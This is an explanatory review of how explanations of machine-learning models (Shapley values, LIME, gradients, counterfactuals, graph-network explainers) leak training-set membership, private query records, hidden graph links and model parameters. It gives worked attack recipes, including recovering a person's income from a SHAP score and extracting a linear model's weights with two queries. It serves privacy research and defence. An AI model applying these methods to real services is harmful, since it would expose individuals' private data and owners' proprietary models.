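# How explanations of machine-learning models leak private data and proprietary models

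## Explanations, graph neural networks and what can leak

An explanation is information released with a model's output to show what the output depended on. Companies attach explanations to credit decisions, medical predictions and content moderation so that people can understand, contest or change a result, and in some settings the law requires them. Suppose a social platform suspends an account and notifies the owner that its model relied mainly on the account's age, the number of messages sent per day and the share of messages containing links. The owner can check those facts. The notice also contains evidence about the platform's model, the values in the owner's profile and, if the model used the owner's contacts, who those contacts are. An outsider who collects enough notices can try to infer each of these.

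Khosla (2022), in *Privacy and Transparency in Graph Machine Learning*, illustrates the conflict between privacy and transparency with the example of Bob. A model refuses him a loan, and the explanation shows which features and connections mattered. An attacker might then try to find out whether Bob was in the training data, who his friends are, or whether he smokes. Research on the subject tries to measure how much the explanation helps the attacker do so.

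### What each kind of explanation releases

A toy lender with two inputs is enough to show the differences. It computes

score = 0.02 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1

and approves anyone at 0 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two missed payments scores −0.3, a refusal.

An input gradient gives the rate at which the model's score changes as each input changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to map which pixels of a photograph most affect an image classifier's score. For the lender's model, the gradient is 0.02 for income and −0.5 for missed payments for every applicant, and these numbers are the model's weights. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input values and describes the model only near those values, but it still directly gives the model's slope there.

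*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which releases one signed number per feature. These numbers, added to a base value (the average prediction), give the prediction for this person. SHAP computes them by revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averaging those changes over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, each number equals weight × (value − average value). If the average applicant earns £40,000 and has missed one payment, the base value is 0.4, income contributes −0.2 and missed payments contribute −0.5, for a total of −0.3. Because the contributions depend on the applicant's own record, anyone who knows the weight and average for income can work out from the −0.2 that the applicant earns £30,000.

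LIME releases a short list of weights from a simple model fitted around a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the input and fits a linear model with at most K features. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. One explanation can take thousands of runs of the model, and the paper's timing test used 5,000. On the toy lender, a LIME fit to the raw values would again return the model's weights, 0.02 and −0.5.

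A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, that gets a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have got it at £45,000. The toy lender behaves the same way, and its counterfactual of £45,000 and two missed payments scores exactly 0, which is the boundary between refusal and approval. The explanation therefore reveals a second complete input and its decision, as well as a point on the boundary. The paper recommends counterfactuals partly because they don't require companies to disclose the model's internals, and it lists trade secrets and other people's privacy among companies' reasons for withholding explanations. This reasoning is sound for a single explanation given to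 a single applicant, but when the model has two features and a straight boundary, two such points are enough to work out the whole boundary.

### How a graph neural network computes

Much sensitive data takes the form of a graph: people joined by friendships, accounts joined by payments, atoms joined by bonds. Graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute on nodes joined by edges, have become the default tool for such data, as *Where Privacy Belongs* (2026), a paper on private explanations for graphs, notes. A GNN works in layers, and Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *Zorro*, write each layer as two steps:

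z_i = AGGREGATE(x_j, for j = i and every neighbour j of i)

x_i (new) = TRANSFORM(z_i)

x_i is the list of numbers that describes node i. The aggregate step combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, for instance by averaging them. The transform step applies a function to the result, using weights the network learns in training.

In an example graph of three people, Ben is friends with Ana and Cleo, who have no link to each other. Each person has one feature. The aggregate step takes the mean, and the transform step subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0.

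| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 6 | 2 | 1 |

In the first layer, Ana averages her 3 with Ben's 0, gets 1.5 and ends at 0.5. Ben averages 3, 0 and 6 and ends at 2. In the second layer, Ana averages her 0.5 with Ben's 2, which already includes Cleo's value. Removing the friendship between Ben and Cleo lowers Ana's final number from 0.25 to 0, so her output contains some information about a link between two other people.

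In a graph neural network with L layers, a node's output depends only on nodes up to L steps away. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) calls this region the node's computation graph and points out that it holds everything the model uses for that node. Linked nodes have overlapping computation graphs, so their outputs often resemble each other, and so do the explanations of those outputs. An attacker can use this resemblance to guess hidden links. The resemblance tends to be strongest under homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra, 2026) measures homophily as the share of edges whose two ends have the same label, and reports 0.81 for Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, and 0.19 for a dataset drawn from the film database IMDB.

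### What GNN explainers return

An explainer is a method that computes explanations. Five explainers appear often in work on graphs, and their outputs differ considerably.

| Explainer | How it works | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | Takes the derivative of the model's prediction with respect to the node's features | One signed number per feature |
| GNNExplainer | Adjusts masks over edges and features to keep the prediction as certain as possible | A small subgraph and a feature mask |
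| GraphLIME | Fits a nonlinear feature-selection model to the node's neighbourhood | The K most important features |
| Zorro | Searches greedily for nodes and features that preserve the prediction when noise replaces the rest | A 0/1 mask over nodes and features |
| Graph-CAM | Multiplies the classifier's weights by each node's final numbers | One score per node |

A mask is a set of importance scores. It is soft if the scores vary continuously and hard if each is 0 or 1. Funke and colleagues favor hard masks, arguing that people find soft ones difficult to read.

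Every edge in a GNNExplainer explanation is an edge of the real graph. The method starts from the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for each unlinked pair, and multiplies every entry by a mask value between 0 and 1. Entries of 0 stay 0, so unlinked pairs are removed when the method discards the low values.

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) explains a model's prediction for one node with a list of features. It collects the features of the nodes within N steps of that node and the model's predictions for them, then keeps the features on which the predictions depend most strongly, dropping those that duplicate each other. The list therefore summarises other people's data, although it is presented as an explanation for one person and looks safer because it contains no nodes or edges.

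Graph-CAM comes from image recognition. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) adapted class activation mapping, a way of highlighting regions of a photograph, to networks that classify molecules. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, write the score of node v as

E_v = Σ_k w_k × F_k,v

where F_k,v is the k-th of the numbers the network has computed for the node and w_k is the classifier's weight on it for the predicted class. If an atom ends with the numbers 0.5 and 0.2 and the weights are 2 and −1, its score is 0.8. A chemist sees a molecule with some atoms lit up.

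### Disclosure without an attack

*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) describes an explanation graph as a compact part of the input graph, with nodes, edges and features all taken from the original. If the operator keeps the input graph private, releasing such a subgraph therefore discloses real neighbours without any attack.

The features matter as much as the edges here, because the definition in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* includes each neighbour's own data.

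Ying and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts which sport a person will take up. When it predicts basketball for one man, the explanation shows a cluster of his friends who like ball games. If the graph were a clinic's contact network and the model predicted diagnoses, the same kind of explanation would be a list of named patients. Olatunji and Funke (2022), in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, exclude node and edge explanations because an adversary who receives them can trivially rebuild large parts of the neighbourhood. They study feature explanations instead, where the leak is less obvious.

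Turning the subgraph into prose can still leak private data. *GraphXAIN* (2024) describes a system that gives a language model the subgraph from GNNExplainer and its nodes' feature values, then prompts it for a readable explanation of the prediction. The system uses only seven nodes and seven features so that readers can follow the explanation, but seven neighbours and their attributes are still a substantial disclosure if the reader had no right to see them.

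Explanations of models that don't use graphs can expose people in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier sorting newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism relied on the names of prolific posters, so a word-by-word explanation of such a model prints those names. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) treat the content of explanations as a risk separate from deliberate attacks. They also warn about methods that explain a decision by showing actual training records.

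The information an explanation leaks depends on who already has the graph. A chemist who submits a molecule knows its bonds, so highlighting atoms in it reveals no new links to the chemist, but it does reveal something about the model.

### What is at risk, and how much the explanation adds

Four different things can leak, and they belong to different people.

- Training records. In membership inference, an attacker decides whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, membership amounts to a diagnosis.
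- The explained person's record. In record reconstruction, an attacker recovers all or part of the private input that an explanation describes. That person need never have been in the training data.
- Hidden links. In link reconstruction, an attacker recovers the edges of a private graph. Olatunji and Funke imagine a company in which the product department holds users' features and the marketing department holds their interactions, which privacy law forbids it to share.
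- The model as intellectual property. In model extraction, an attacker uses the answers of the target model, the model under attack, to build a copy known as a surrogate. Ma and colleagues note that owners of drug-screening models typically offer them only as online services to prevent this.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) systematizes attacks that use explanations. It covers 25 studies: 13 on extraction, nine on membership and four on reconstruction, with one study counted in two categories. The only graph attack among them concerns extraction, so evidence on hidden links has to come from other studies.

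A successful attack on a system that gives explanations does not prove that the explanations were to blame. The predictions alone may have leaked enough. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define what this report calls marginal leakage, an attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it, all else equal:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the measure of success, A the attack, o the model's output, e the explanation, K the attacker's background knowledge and Q the number of queries allowed. If an attack correctly identifies 60% of hidden attributes from predictions alone and 68% when it also has explanations, the marginal leakage is eight percentage points. The 68% alone would be little help in deciding whether to switch the explanations off.

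Few studies isolate this difference. Researchers who add explanations to an attack often change the query strategy, the training method or the surrogate's architecture at the same time. Oksuz and colleagues point to a membership attack that substantially outperformed older methods even without explanations. The headline figure for that attack therefore reflects both a better procedure and the extra information in the explanations.

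### Five routes to an explanation

The same explanation may be easy or nearly impossible for an attacker to obtain. Oksuz and colleagues identify five routes:

- Released on query. The attacker sends an input, and the service returns the output with its explanation. The operator can change what the service returns.
- Derived by the attacker. The attacker computes an explanation from the model's predictions, or trains a surrogate and explains that. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so switching off the official explanations leaves this route open.
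- Leaked from another user. Someone shares a report, or an attacker intercepts or steals it. The attacker can first submit records of their own to learn how reports relate to inputs, then work backwards from the victim's report.
- Privileged access. The attacker uses quantities that normally only developers or auditors see, such as influence scores, which estimate how much a training record affected the model.
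- Published global explainer. The operator publishes a simple model, perhaps a decision tree, that approximates the full one. Limits on queries are no help after publication.

The common label "black-box" hides these differences. Security researchers use it for any attack in which the model's parameters stay secret, so it covers both a service that returns only "approved" or "refused" and one that returns a full gradient. With the toy lender, one gradient reveals both weights. Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to name three parties: the caller who queries the service, the data subject whose record the explanation describes, and the adversary. For example, if a customer legitimately requests her own report and emails it to a broker, and someone then breaks into the broker's mailbox, checking the caller's identity would not prevent the leak.

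### Measures of leakage and protection

AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random true case above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If an attack gives two real friendships scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two pairs of strangers 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks the friendship higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so its AUC is 0.75. Olatunji and Funke use AUC because it doesn't require choosing a single cut-off score, which might suit one dataset but not another.

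An attack that infers a graph's links can have a high AUC and still produce a list of links that is mostly false. Huang and colleagues count 2,708 nodes and 5,429 links in the Cora graph, so only one in 675 of its roughly 3.7 million possible pairs is a real link. An attack that wrongly accepts 1% of the unlinked pairs would report about 36,600 false links, nearly seven times the number of real ones.

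The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a more practical measure, because it shows how many members an attacker can identify while making very few false accusations. One membership attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, on a credit dataset, has an AUC of only 0.679, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it identifies 5.13% of members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would correctly identify about 51 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. The attack misses most members, but about five in six of the people it flags here are members.

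Agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target model give the same output. A surrogate that matches the target on 930 of 1,000 inputs has 93% agreement, whether or not those shared answers are correct. Agreement also depends on which inputs are tested, since a surrogate can match the target on ordinary cases but miss a rarely used branch of a decision tree.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. Many papers confusingly call both agreement and faithfulness "fidelity". Funke and colleagues measure faithfulness by holding the selected features fixed, replacing the rest with random values and counting how often the prediction stays the same. If it stays the same in 90 of 100 replacements, the score is 0.9. They use random values because zeros can mislead. For example, a model that outputs 1 whenever its inputs sum to at least 0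 still outputs 1 when every input is zero, so an explanation that selects no features would pass the test. In Olatunji and Funke's experiments, gradient explanations were the least faithful and leaked the most about the graph, so low faithfulness does not make an explanation safe to release.

Differential privacy is a guarantee about how much any one record, or any one edge, can affect what the operator releases. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, a mechanism R must satisfy

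Pr[R(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether Bob's record is in the data can reach at most 52% confidence at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5. Operators usually meet the guarantee by adding noise. With the Laplace mechanism, the scale of the noise is the largest change one record can cause, divided by ε. If that change is 1, the scale is 10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 at ε = 5. Some mechanisms, including the common one with Gaussian noise, also allow a small probability δ outside the strict bound. A lot can still leak under a loose budget. At ε = 5, Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt hidden links from noisy explanations with an AUC above 0.7 on five of seven datasets.

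The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If an operator trains a model with differential privacy, explanations computed from that model alone keep the protection for the training records. The guarantee does not cover the data a new customer submits for a decision, and it does not stop anyone from copying the model. On a graph, the operator must also choose whether to protect single edges or whole people. For a person with 200 friends, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each friendship permits a combined ε of 200, which is no meaningful protection for the set of friendships as a whole.

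## Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record, such as Bob's medical file, and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Explanations can help because the model is often more certain about a person in the training data than about a similar person outside it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error on the training records, which tends to push the decision boundary (where the model switches from one answer to another) away from them.

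With one weight for income and one for missed payments, the toy lender cannot bend its boundary around a single applicant. A large neural network can, and this usually leads to overfitting, where the model does much better on its training records than on new ones.

### The spread of a feature attribution

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this into an attack on gradient explanations. They measure how widely the scores in an explanation spread around their average:

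Var(φ) = Σ_i (φ_i − φ̄)²

Here φ_i is the score of feature i and φ̄ is the average score. The attacker calls a record a member if the variance is below a threshold.

The variance reflects distance from the boundary because classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with an S-shaped curve, which is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. Suppose the toy lender reported a probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + e^−score). The gradient for each feature would be the feature's weight times p(1 − p). For an applicant exactly on the boundary, p is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.005 for income and −0.125 for missed payments. For an applicant with a score of 4, p is 0.98 and the gradients shrink to about 0.0004 and −0.009, which makes the variance 200 times smaller. Shokri and colleagues found that adding up the absolute values of the feature scores worked just as well as the variance, because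 the size of those scores is what matters.

To choose the threshold, the attacker trains stand-ins for the target model, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into these models, and so can see which threshold best separates members from non-members. Three shadow models were enough to come close to the best possible threshold.

The experiments covered six datasets, with 100 attacks on each. Half of the candidate records were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

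| Dataset | Features | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
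| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| Adult (census records) | 14 before encoding | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The Hospital and Adult models barely overfit, and no attack worked on them, even one that used the model's loss (its error on the record's true label). But overfitting did not guarantee that an attack would work. The CIFAR-100 model overfit the most, yet the variance of the gradient differed so much between photographs that a single threshold was useless. The number of features also mattered. On artificial data, the size of the gradient had almost no relation to membership with 100 features or fewer, but a clear relation appeared somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 features.

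These experiments show little additional leakage from explanations. When Shokri and colleagues gave an attack the explanation, the prediction and the loss together, it did no better than with the most informative of the three alone. On this evidence, a gradient explanation is most dangerous when a service returns it with only a label, because the attacker then has no probabilities to use instead.

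Explanations that rely on altered copies of the input appeared safer. Neither SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies, nor LIME gave the attacker an advantage. Shokri and colleagues conjecture that the altered copies are unlike any real data, so training did not determine how the model should behave on them. An average over such copies describes the model's behaviour on them and hides what is special about the record itself. They regard this as a defect in the explanations, because the models had memorised many training records and a good explanation should reflect that.

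The evidence on LIME was thin. Each explanation took seconds to compute, so the LIME tests used models trained on only 1,000 records. On Purchase, the gradient attack also failed at that size, so LIME's result there is uninformative. Texas was the only dataset where the gradient leaked membership and LIME did not. Later attacks, described below, inferred membership from both LIME and SmoothGrad.

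Some explanations reveal membership directly, without a statistical attack. Shokri and colleagues also studied a method that explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. A training record is often among the strongest influences on its own prediction, so an attacker can submit Bob's record and check whether the explanation includes it. A match proves membership. Unusual records have more influence, and the data of minorities was at particular risk.

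### Distance to a counterfactual

A counterfactual shows what changes to a record would turn a refusal into an approval, and the size of those changes gives the attacker a more direct measure of the record's distance from the boundary. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2023) presents two attacks that use this distance. Both need only the record and one counterfactual for it, not the true label or the model's probabilities.

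The simpler attack calls a record a member if its counterfactual is further away than some threshold. But a large distance may just mean that the applicant has a very poor credit history. The second attack therefore asks whether the distance is surprising for this record, using a likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr[distance | record in the training data] / Pr[distance | record not in the training data]

Estimating the top half would mean training new models for every candidate, which is too expensive, so the attack estimates only the bottom half:

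1. Train a set of shadow models on fresh data from the same population.
2. Ask each one for a counterfactual for the candidate record, and note the distance.
3. Take the logarithms of these distances and fit a bell curve to them.
4. Call the record a member if the real model's distance is so large that only, say, 1% of non-members would exceed it.

Suppose the logarithms average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical distance is then 2.7 and the 1% cut-off is 8.7. A real distance of 10 would mark the record as a member and a distance of 5 would not. (The paper's pseudocode prints the two labels the other way round, but its text describes the test as given here.)

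Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the attacks on census data (Adult), hospital data (Diabetes) and home-equity credit data (HELOC), with three ways of generating counterfactuals. The likelihood-ratio attack gave these results:

| Dataset | Method of generating counterfactuals | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gradient search | 0.499 | 1.58% |
| Adult | Random search | 0.510 | 0.95% |
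| Adult | Generative model | 0.507 | 1.34% |
| HELOC | Gradient search | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| HELOC | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| HELOC | Generative model | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| Diabetes | Gradient search | 0.505 | 1.13% |
| Diabetes | Random search | 0.505 | 1.59% |

Random guessing would find 1% of members, so most of the Adult and Diabetes results are close to chance. (The generative method found no counterfactuals for Diabetes.) The abstract's claim of "significant privacy leakage" fits the HELOC data much better than the other two datasets.

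Even the best HELOC result does not support the theory behind the attack. To get it, Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the test and call a record a member if its counterfactual was unusually close. They suggest that the generative model used to produce the counterfactuals was responsible. Such models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training data, so the counterfactuals may lie closer to members than to non-members. If so, the leak came from the tool that generated the explanations, and a bank could leak data this way even if its lending model had memorised nothing.

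The theory fit the results better on artificial data with many features. With logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the distances of members and non-members differed more as the number of features rose from 100 into the thousands, and the likelihood-ratio attack beat attacks with access to the model's loss. Among neural networks, a larger one made the attack much stronger at 150 features but not at 50. All three real datasets had fewer than 50 features.

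A more recent experiment found a large effect with only 14 features. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, attacked a model that predicts from brain-signal (EEG) readings whether a person's eyes are open. They trained a classifier on the outputs of shadow models to tell members from non-members. The attack was 58% accurate with predictions alone and 77% accurate with counterfactuals added.

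Almost all of the gain from counterfactuals came from finding more members. Recall, the share of members that the attack caught, also rose from 58% to 77%, while precision, the share of its accusations that were correct, rose only from 70% to 71%. It is unclear how far 58% is above guessing. Against one privately trained version of the model, the attack without counterfactuals scored just 26%, which would be far below chance if half of the candidates were members, so the baseline was probably not 50%.

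### Confidence about a few people

Suppose an attack examines 10,000 records, half of them members. It identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 9,900. It will be right about 5,050 times. This accuracy of 50.5% looks harmless, even though the attack has exposed 100 people.

Real attacks get closer to this pattern by using a separate baseline for each record. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) does this with the variance of feature attributions. The attacker trains some shadow models with the candidate's record and some without it, measures the variance of each model's explanation, and fits a bell curve to each group. The attacker then compares how likely the real model's variance is under each curve.

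A single variance threshold would treat two patients with the same variance alike, even if that variance is strong evidence of membership for only one of them. Suppose the explanations for Dev and Ella both have a variance of 3. Dev's case is ordinary, and shadow models give an average variance of 3 when trained on his record and 3.5 when not, with a standard deviation of 2 either way. A variance of 3 is then only 1.03 times as likely if he was in the training data as if he wasn't, so an attacker who started at even odds would end up 51% confident that he was. Ella has a rare combination of symptoms, and her averages are 3 with her record in the training data and 9 without it, with the same standard deviation. For her, a variance of 3 is 90 times as likely if she was in the training data, so the attacker would end up 99% confident.

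On CIFAR-10, this refinement raised the AUC only from 0.56 to 0.61, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it raised the share of members found from 1.1% to 12%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, each version would wrongly flag about 10 non-members, but the simple threshold would find 11 members and the likelihood ratio would find 120. More than nine in ten of those flagged by the likelihood ratio would be members.

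Most people are not in any given training set, which makes the attacker's job harder. If the candidates were 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, the same attack would still identify 120 members but would also wrongly flag 990 non-members, so only about one in nine people flagged would be a member. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce these numbers to about 25 members and 99 non-members. The attack is most threatening when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone is in the data.

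A version that adds up the absolute values of the scores did better still, finding 15.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. An attack of the same design using the model's loss found 9.5%. Shokri and colleagues had found that explanations added nothing once the attacker knew the loss, so this suggests their simple statistic missed part of what a gradient reveals. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a brief proof of concept. The choice of explainer also made a large difference. With a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, the variance attack found only 1.8% of members.

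### Perturbing the features marked as important

An attacker can also use an explanation to choose further queries. *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with images, according to Oksuz and colleagues. The attacker ranks a candidate image's pixels by their importance in the explanation, alters the most or least important regions, and records how the model's confidence falls. A classifier then uses the shape of that decline to predict whether the image was in the training data.

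When the attack alters important features, the model's confidence should fall more for members than for non-members. For instance, as the alterations grow, confidence might fall from 0.99 to 0.80 to 0.30 for a member, and from 0.85 to 0.75 to 0.55 for a non-member. Predictions for members can still be stable under the very small changes that a gradient describes, because this attack makes large ones. A model that has memorised a photograph by a few details could give a steady prediction under slight noise and still fail when those details disappear.

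On CIFAR-100, the attack reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 across seven explainers and found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A version that used no explanations, and instead divided each image into segments and perturbed those, also substantially outperformed older attacks. Much of the gain therefore came from querying the model repeatedly with altered images, which an attacker can do even if the service provides no explanations.

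The narrow range of scores supports the same conclusion. The seven explainers work very differently, so if the attack depended heavily on what they revealed, some would probably help much more than others.

### Fifteen explainers compared

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, removed the predictions altogether. Their attacker sees only explanations, trains a shadow model, and teaches a classifier to separate the explanations of members from those of non-members. They tested 15 explainers at their default settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. These are some of the results:

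| Explainer | What it returns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | The smallest set of features that keeps the prediction fixed | 45.4% | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| ProtoDash | Representative examples with weights | 14.9% | 14.9% | 53.0% |
| Deconvolution | A modified gradient | 16.1% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| Saliency map | The absolute value of the gradient | 5.2% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
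| LIME | Weights of a simple local model | 10.3% | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| SHAP | Contributions that add up to the prediction | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Occlusion | The drop in score when a region is hidden | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

*Share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.*

These figures are best read as a worst case. When Ben Hmida and colleagues first used the standard recipe on CIFAR-10, they found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members, where guessing would find 0.1%. For SmoothGrad, the figure rose from 0.07% to 10.38% after they trained the attack on non-members drawn from a different distribution from the members, ran it with 20 random seeds and kept the best result. The change of distribution is more worrying, because the attack may partly learn to tell two kinds of image apart. If the members and non-members in the test set differ in the same way, its score may partly reflect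 that difference instead of membership.

The attacker in the main experiment also started with 10,000 of the target's real training images. When the attacker started with separate data instead, the share of members found fell to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and 4.6% for LIME, but rose for some other explainers.

The paper's main claim is that default settings leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work reported. On CIFAR-100, however, the attack by Liu and colleagues found more members for five of the seven explainers tested with both attacks, though it had the advantage of access to the model's other outputs.

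Ben Hmida and colleagues trace the leakage to three properties of an explanation:

- Sparsity: a few features carry most of the score.
- Outliers: some gradient values are extreme.
- Sensitivity: a small change in the input alters the explanation a lot.

These findings come from experiments that varied the explainers' settings and measured how the leakage changed. For example, hiding larger regions in Occlusion made membership harder to detect, as did dividing the image into fewer segments in SHAP. Changing one setting can alter several properties at once, so the experiments don't establish how much each property contributes to the leakage.

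The properties are still a better guide to leakage than the type of explainer. Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explainers are the most vulnerable, but in their results Anchors, which works by altering the input, leaks the most on two of the three datasets. Shokri and colleagues had expected explainers that alter the input to be safe. Occlusion also alters the input, but it leaks very little.

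It is unclear how much reducing overfitting would help an operator. In Shokri and colleagues' experiments, the attack grew stronger the longer the model trained on the same records. Ben Hmida and colleagues raised their CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80% but report that leakage fell by only 0.2% on average, from which they infer that the explainers are the main cause. Their figures for seven explainers show an average drop of about two percentage points, nearly all of it from Grad-CAM++, a method that highlights image regions, where leakage fell from 18% to 6%. Leakage from the other six hardly changed. This would fit their conclusion, but it would also be expected if the attack were partly recognising different kinds of image, since a better-trained model would not remove that difference.

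## Recovering the private record behind an explanation

Nadia applies for a loan. The lender's model rejects her application, and she receives a report with a score for each feature. The lender trained the model before she applied, so her record was not in the training data. An attacker who obtains the report can still use it to recover private values from her record, such as her income, because the scores depend on the values she submitted.

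Query-record privacy concerns people like Nadia, whose cases a model decides, while training-record privacy concerns the people whose data was used to build the model. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) say explanations can leak information about both groups.

In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) attacked seven explainers and extracted training data from four. One of the seven draws a line for every training record, showing how the prediction for that record would change if a feature such as age varied. Müssener and colleagues chose only explainers whose output contains at least one unprocessed training value, so their results don't extend to explainers in general.

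Measures that stop a model from memorising its training records do little to protect Nadia. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tried dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a neural network during training. Dropout generally made their reconstruction of query records more accurate, because it smooths the model's decision boundary and a smoother model is easier to work backwards from.

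### Exact recovery from a linear model

The contributions that SHAP reports are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a linear model with independent features, such as the toy lender's, each one is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can therefore recover the value:

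x_i = mean_i + s_i / w_i

where x_i is the person's value for feature i, mean_i the average, s_i the Shapley value and w_i the weight.

If Nadia's report from the toy lender shows +0.3 for income, she earns 40 + 0.3/0.02 = 55 thousand pounds. If it shows −1 for missed payments, where the weight is −0.5 and the average is 1, she has missed 1 + (−1)/(−0.5) = 3 payments.

An attacker can work out the weights and averages even if the lender doesn't publish them. Suppose the attacker applies twice, with incomes of £20,000 and £60,000, and sees income scores of −0.4 and +0.4. The score rises by 0.8 over £40,000, so the weight is 0.02 per £1,000, and it crosses zero at £40,000, which is the average. Because each score depends only on its own feature, the attacker can change every other feature in the same two applications, and so recover the weights and averages of a linear model of any size with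 two queries.

In *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a Japanese thesis summary, Toma proved a version of this result that replaces the averages with a fixed reference record. The formula then holds for a linear model even if the features are correlated. An attacker with more records than there are features can fit an ordinary linear regression from scores to features and recover every value exactly.

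The formula does not work for nonlinear models. Suppose the lender's model gave the same income score to everyone who earned £60,000 or more. The report would then reveal only that Nadia earned at least £60,000. If the model also counted income less heavily for people with missed payments, her income score would depend on her missed payments too, and the attacker could no longer recover the two features one at a time.

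A small example in Toma's summary, with four features, five records for the attacker and five victims, shows how much the match between model and attack matters:

| Target model | Attacker's method | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Linear regression | 0.00 |
| Linear regression | Decision tree | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | Linear regression | 0.54 |
| Decision tree | Decision tree | 0.80 |

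An attacker who ignored the explanations and guessed each feature's average among the five known records would have an error of about 0.76. Both attacks that used a decision tree had larger errors, even though one of them targeted a model that leaks everything. Ten records are too few to measure the risk for nonlinear models, but the example shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

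Approximation also limits the attacker. The number of model runs needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature, so commercial services estimate the values, often from a random sample of the orders in which the features could be revealed. In Nadia's report, an error of 0.05 in a score would shift her recovered income by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, or £2,500. The same error would shift her missed payments by only 0.1, which rounding to a whole number would remove. Features with more influence on the score are easier to recover from a noisy report.

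Luo and colleagues express this as the amount of information that a score carries about its feature:

I = ½ log₂(variance of the score / variance of the sampling noise)

If the scores have a standard deviation four times that of the noise, the formula gives 2 bits, roughly enough to place someone in one of four equally common income bands. The information falls to zero only when the scores vary no more than the noise, which would make the explanation useless to Nadia too. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions and treats the person's other features as fixed, so it can overstate the leak from a model in which features interact.

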